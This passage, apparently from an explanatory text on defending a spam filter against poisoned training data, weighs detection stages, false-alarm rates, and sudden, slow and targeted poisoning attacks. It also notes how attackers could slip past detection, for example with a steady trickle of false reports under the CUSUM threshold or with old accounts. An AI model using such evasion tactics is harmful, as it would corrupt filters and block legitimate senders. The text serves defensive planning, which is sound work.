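| Trial training | Train with and without the batch, and compare mistakes on test messages | Probably caught | Probably missed, unless the trial also compares the new filter with January's | Caught only if the test messages include similar bids |

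After these stages, a named employee decides whether to release the new filter, retrain it without a suspect source or keep the old one. If each of the five stages raises a false alarm in 2% of clean weeks, independently of the others, there will be at least one false alarm in about 10% of clean weeks, or about five weeks a year. That leaves the employee time to investigate each alarm. If there were a false alarm every week, staff would probably start approving batches without much thought.

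The provider has to test the stages together because the source checks can hide the sudden attack from the batch test. If the source checks discard 500 of the 600 false reports first, the remaining 100 raise the count by only 2.5 standard deviations, which is not enough to trigger the batch test. The batch test should therefore count every report, including those the provider has already decided to discard. If the attacker uses old accounts to avoid the source checks, all 600 reports reach the batch test and raise the count by 15 standard deviations.

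The slow attack grows at the same rate as in the earlier example of fixed and moving references, so only the fixed reference detects it. By the time the alarm sounds, the filter has learned from 552 false reports. A provider that deletes its saved filters after 12 weeks would have only January's left from before the attack.

A team that knows the settings could do better by sending a steady 20 false reports a week. About 760 would typically reach the filter before CUSUM raised an alarm.

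The 30 targeted messages have correct labels, so they don't conflict with the January filter's predictions. They raise the week's spam share by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Counting phrases might turn up the rival's product names, but among many harmless phrases. Unless the rival has supplied past bids for trial training, the first sign of the attack may be a complaint about a missing bid.

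The provider then has to trace the 30 messages, restore an earlier filter and retrain. It can rehearse this by planting messages about an invented company in the isolated copy and giving another employee only the complaint to work from. If the rehearsal takes three days, the filter will probably keep blocking the rival's bids for about three days after the rival complains.
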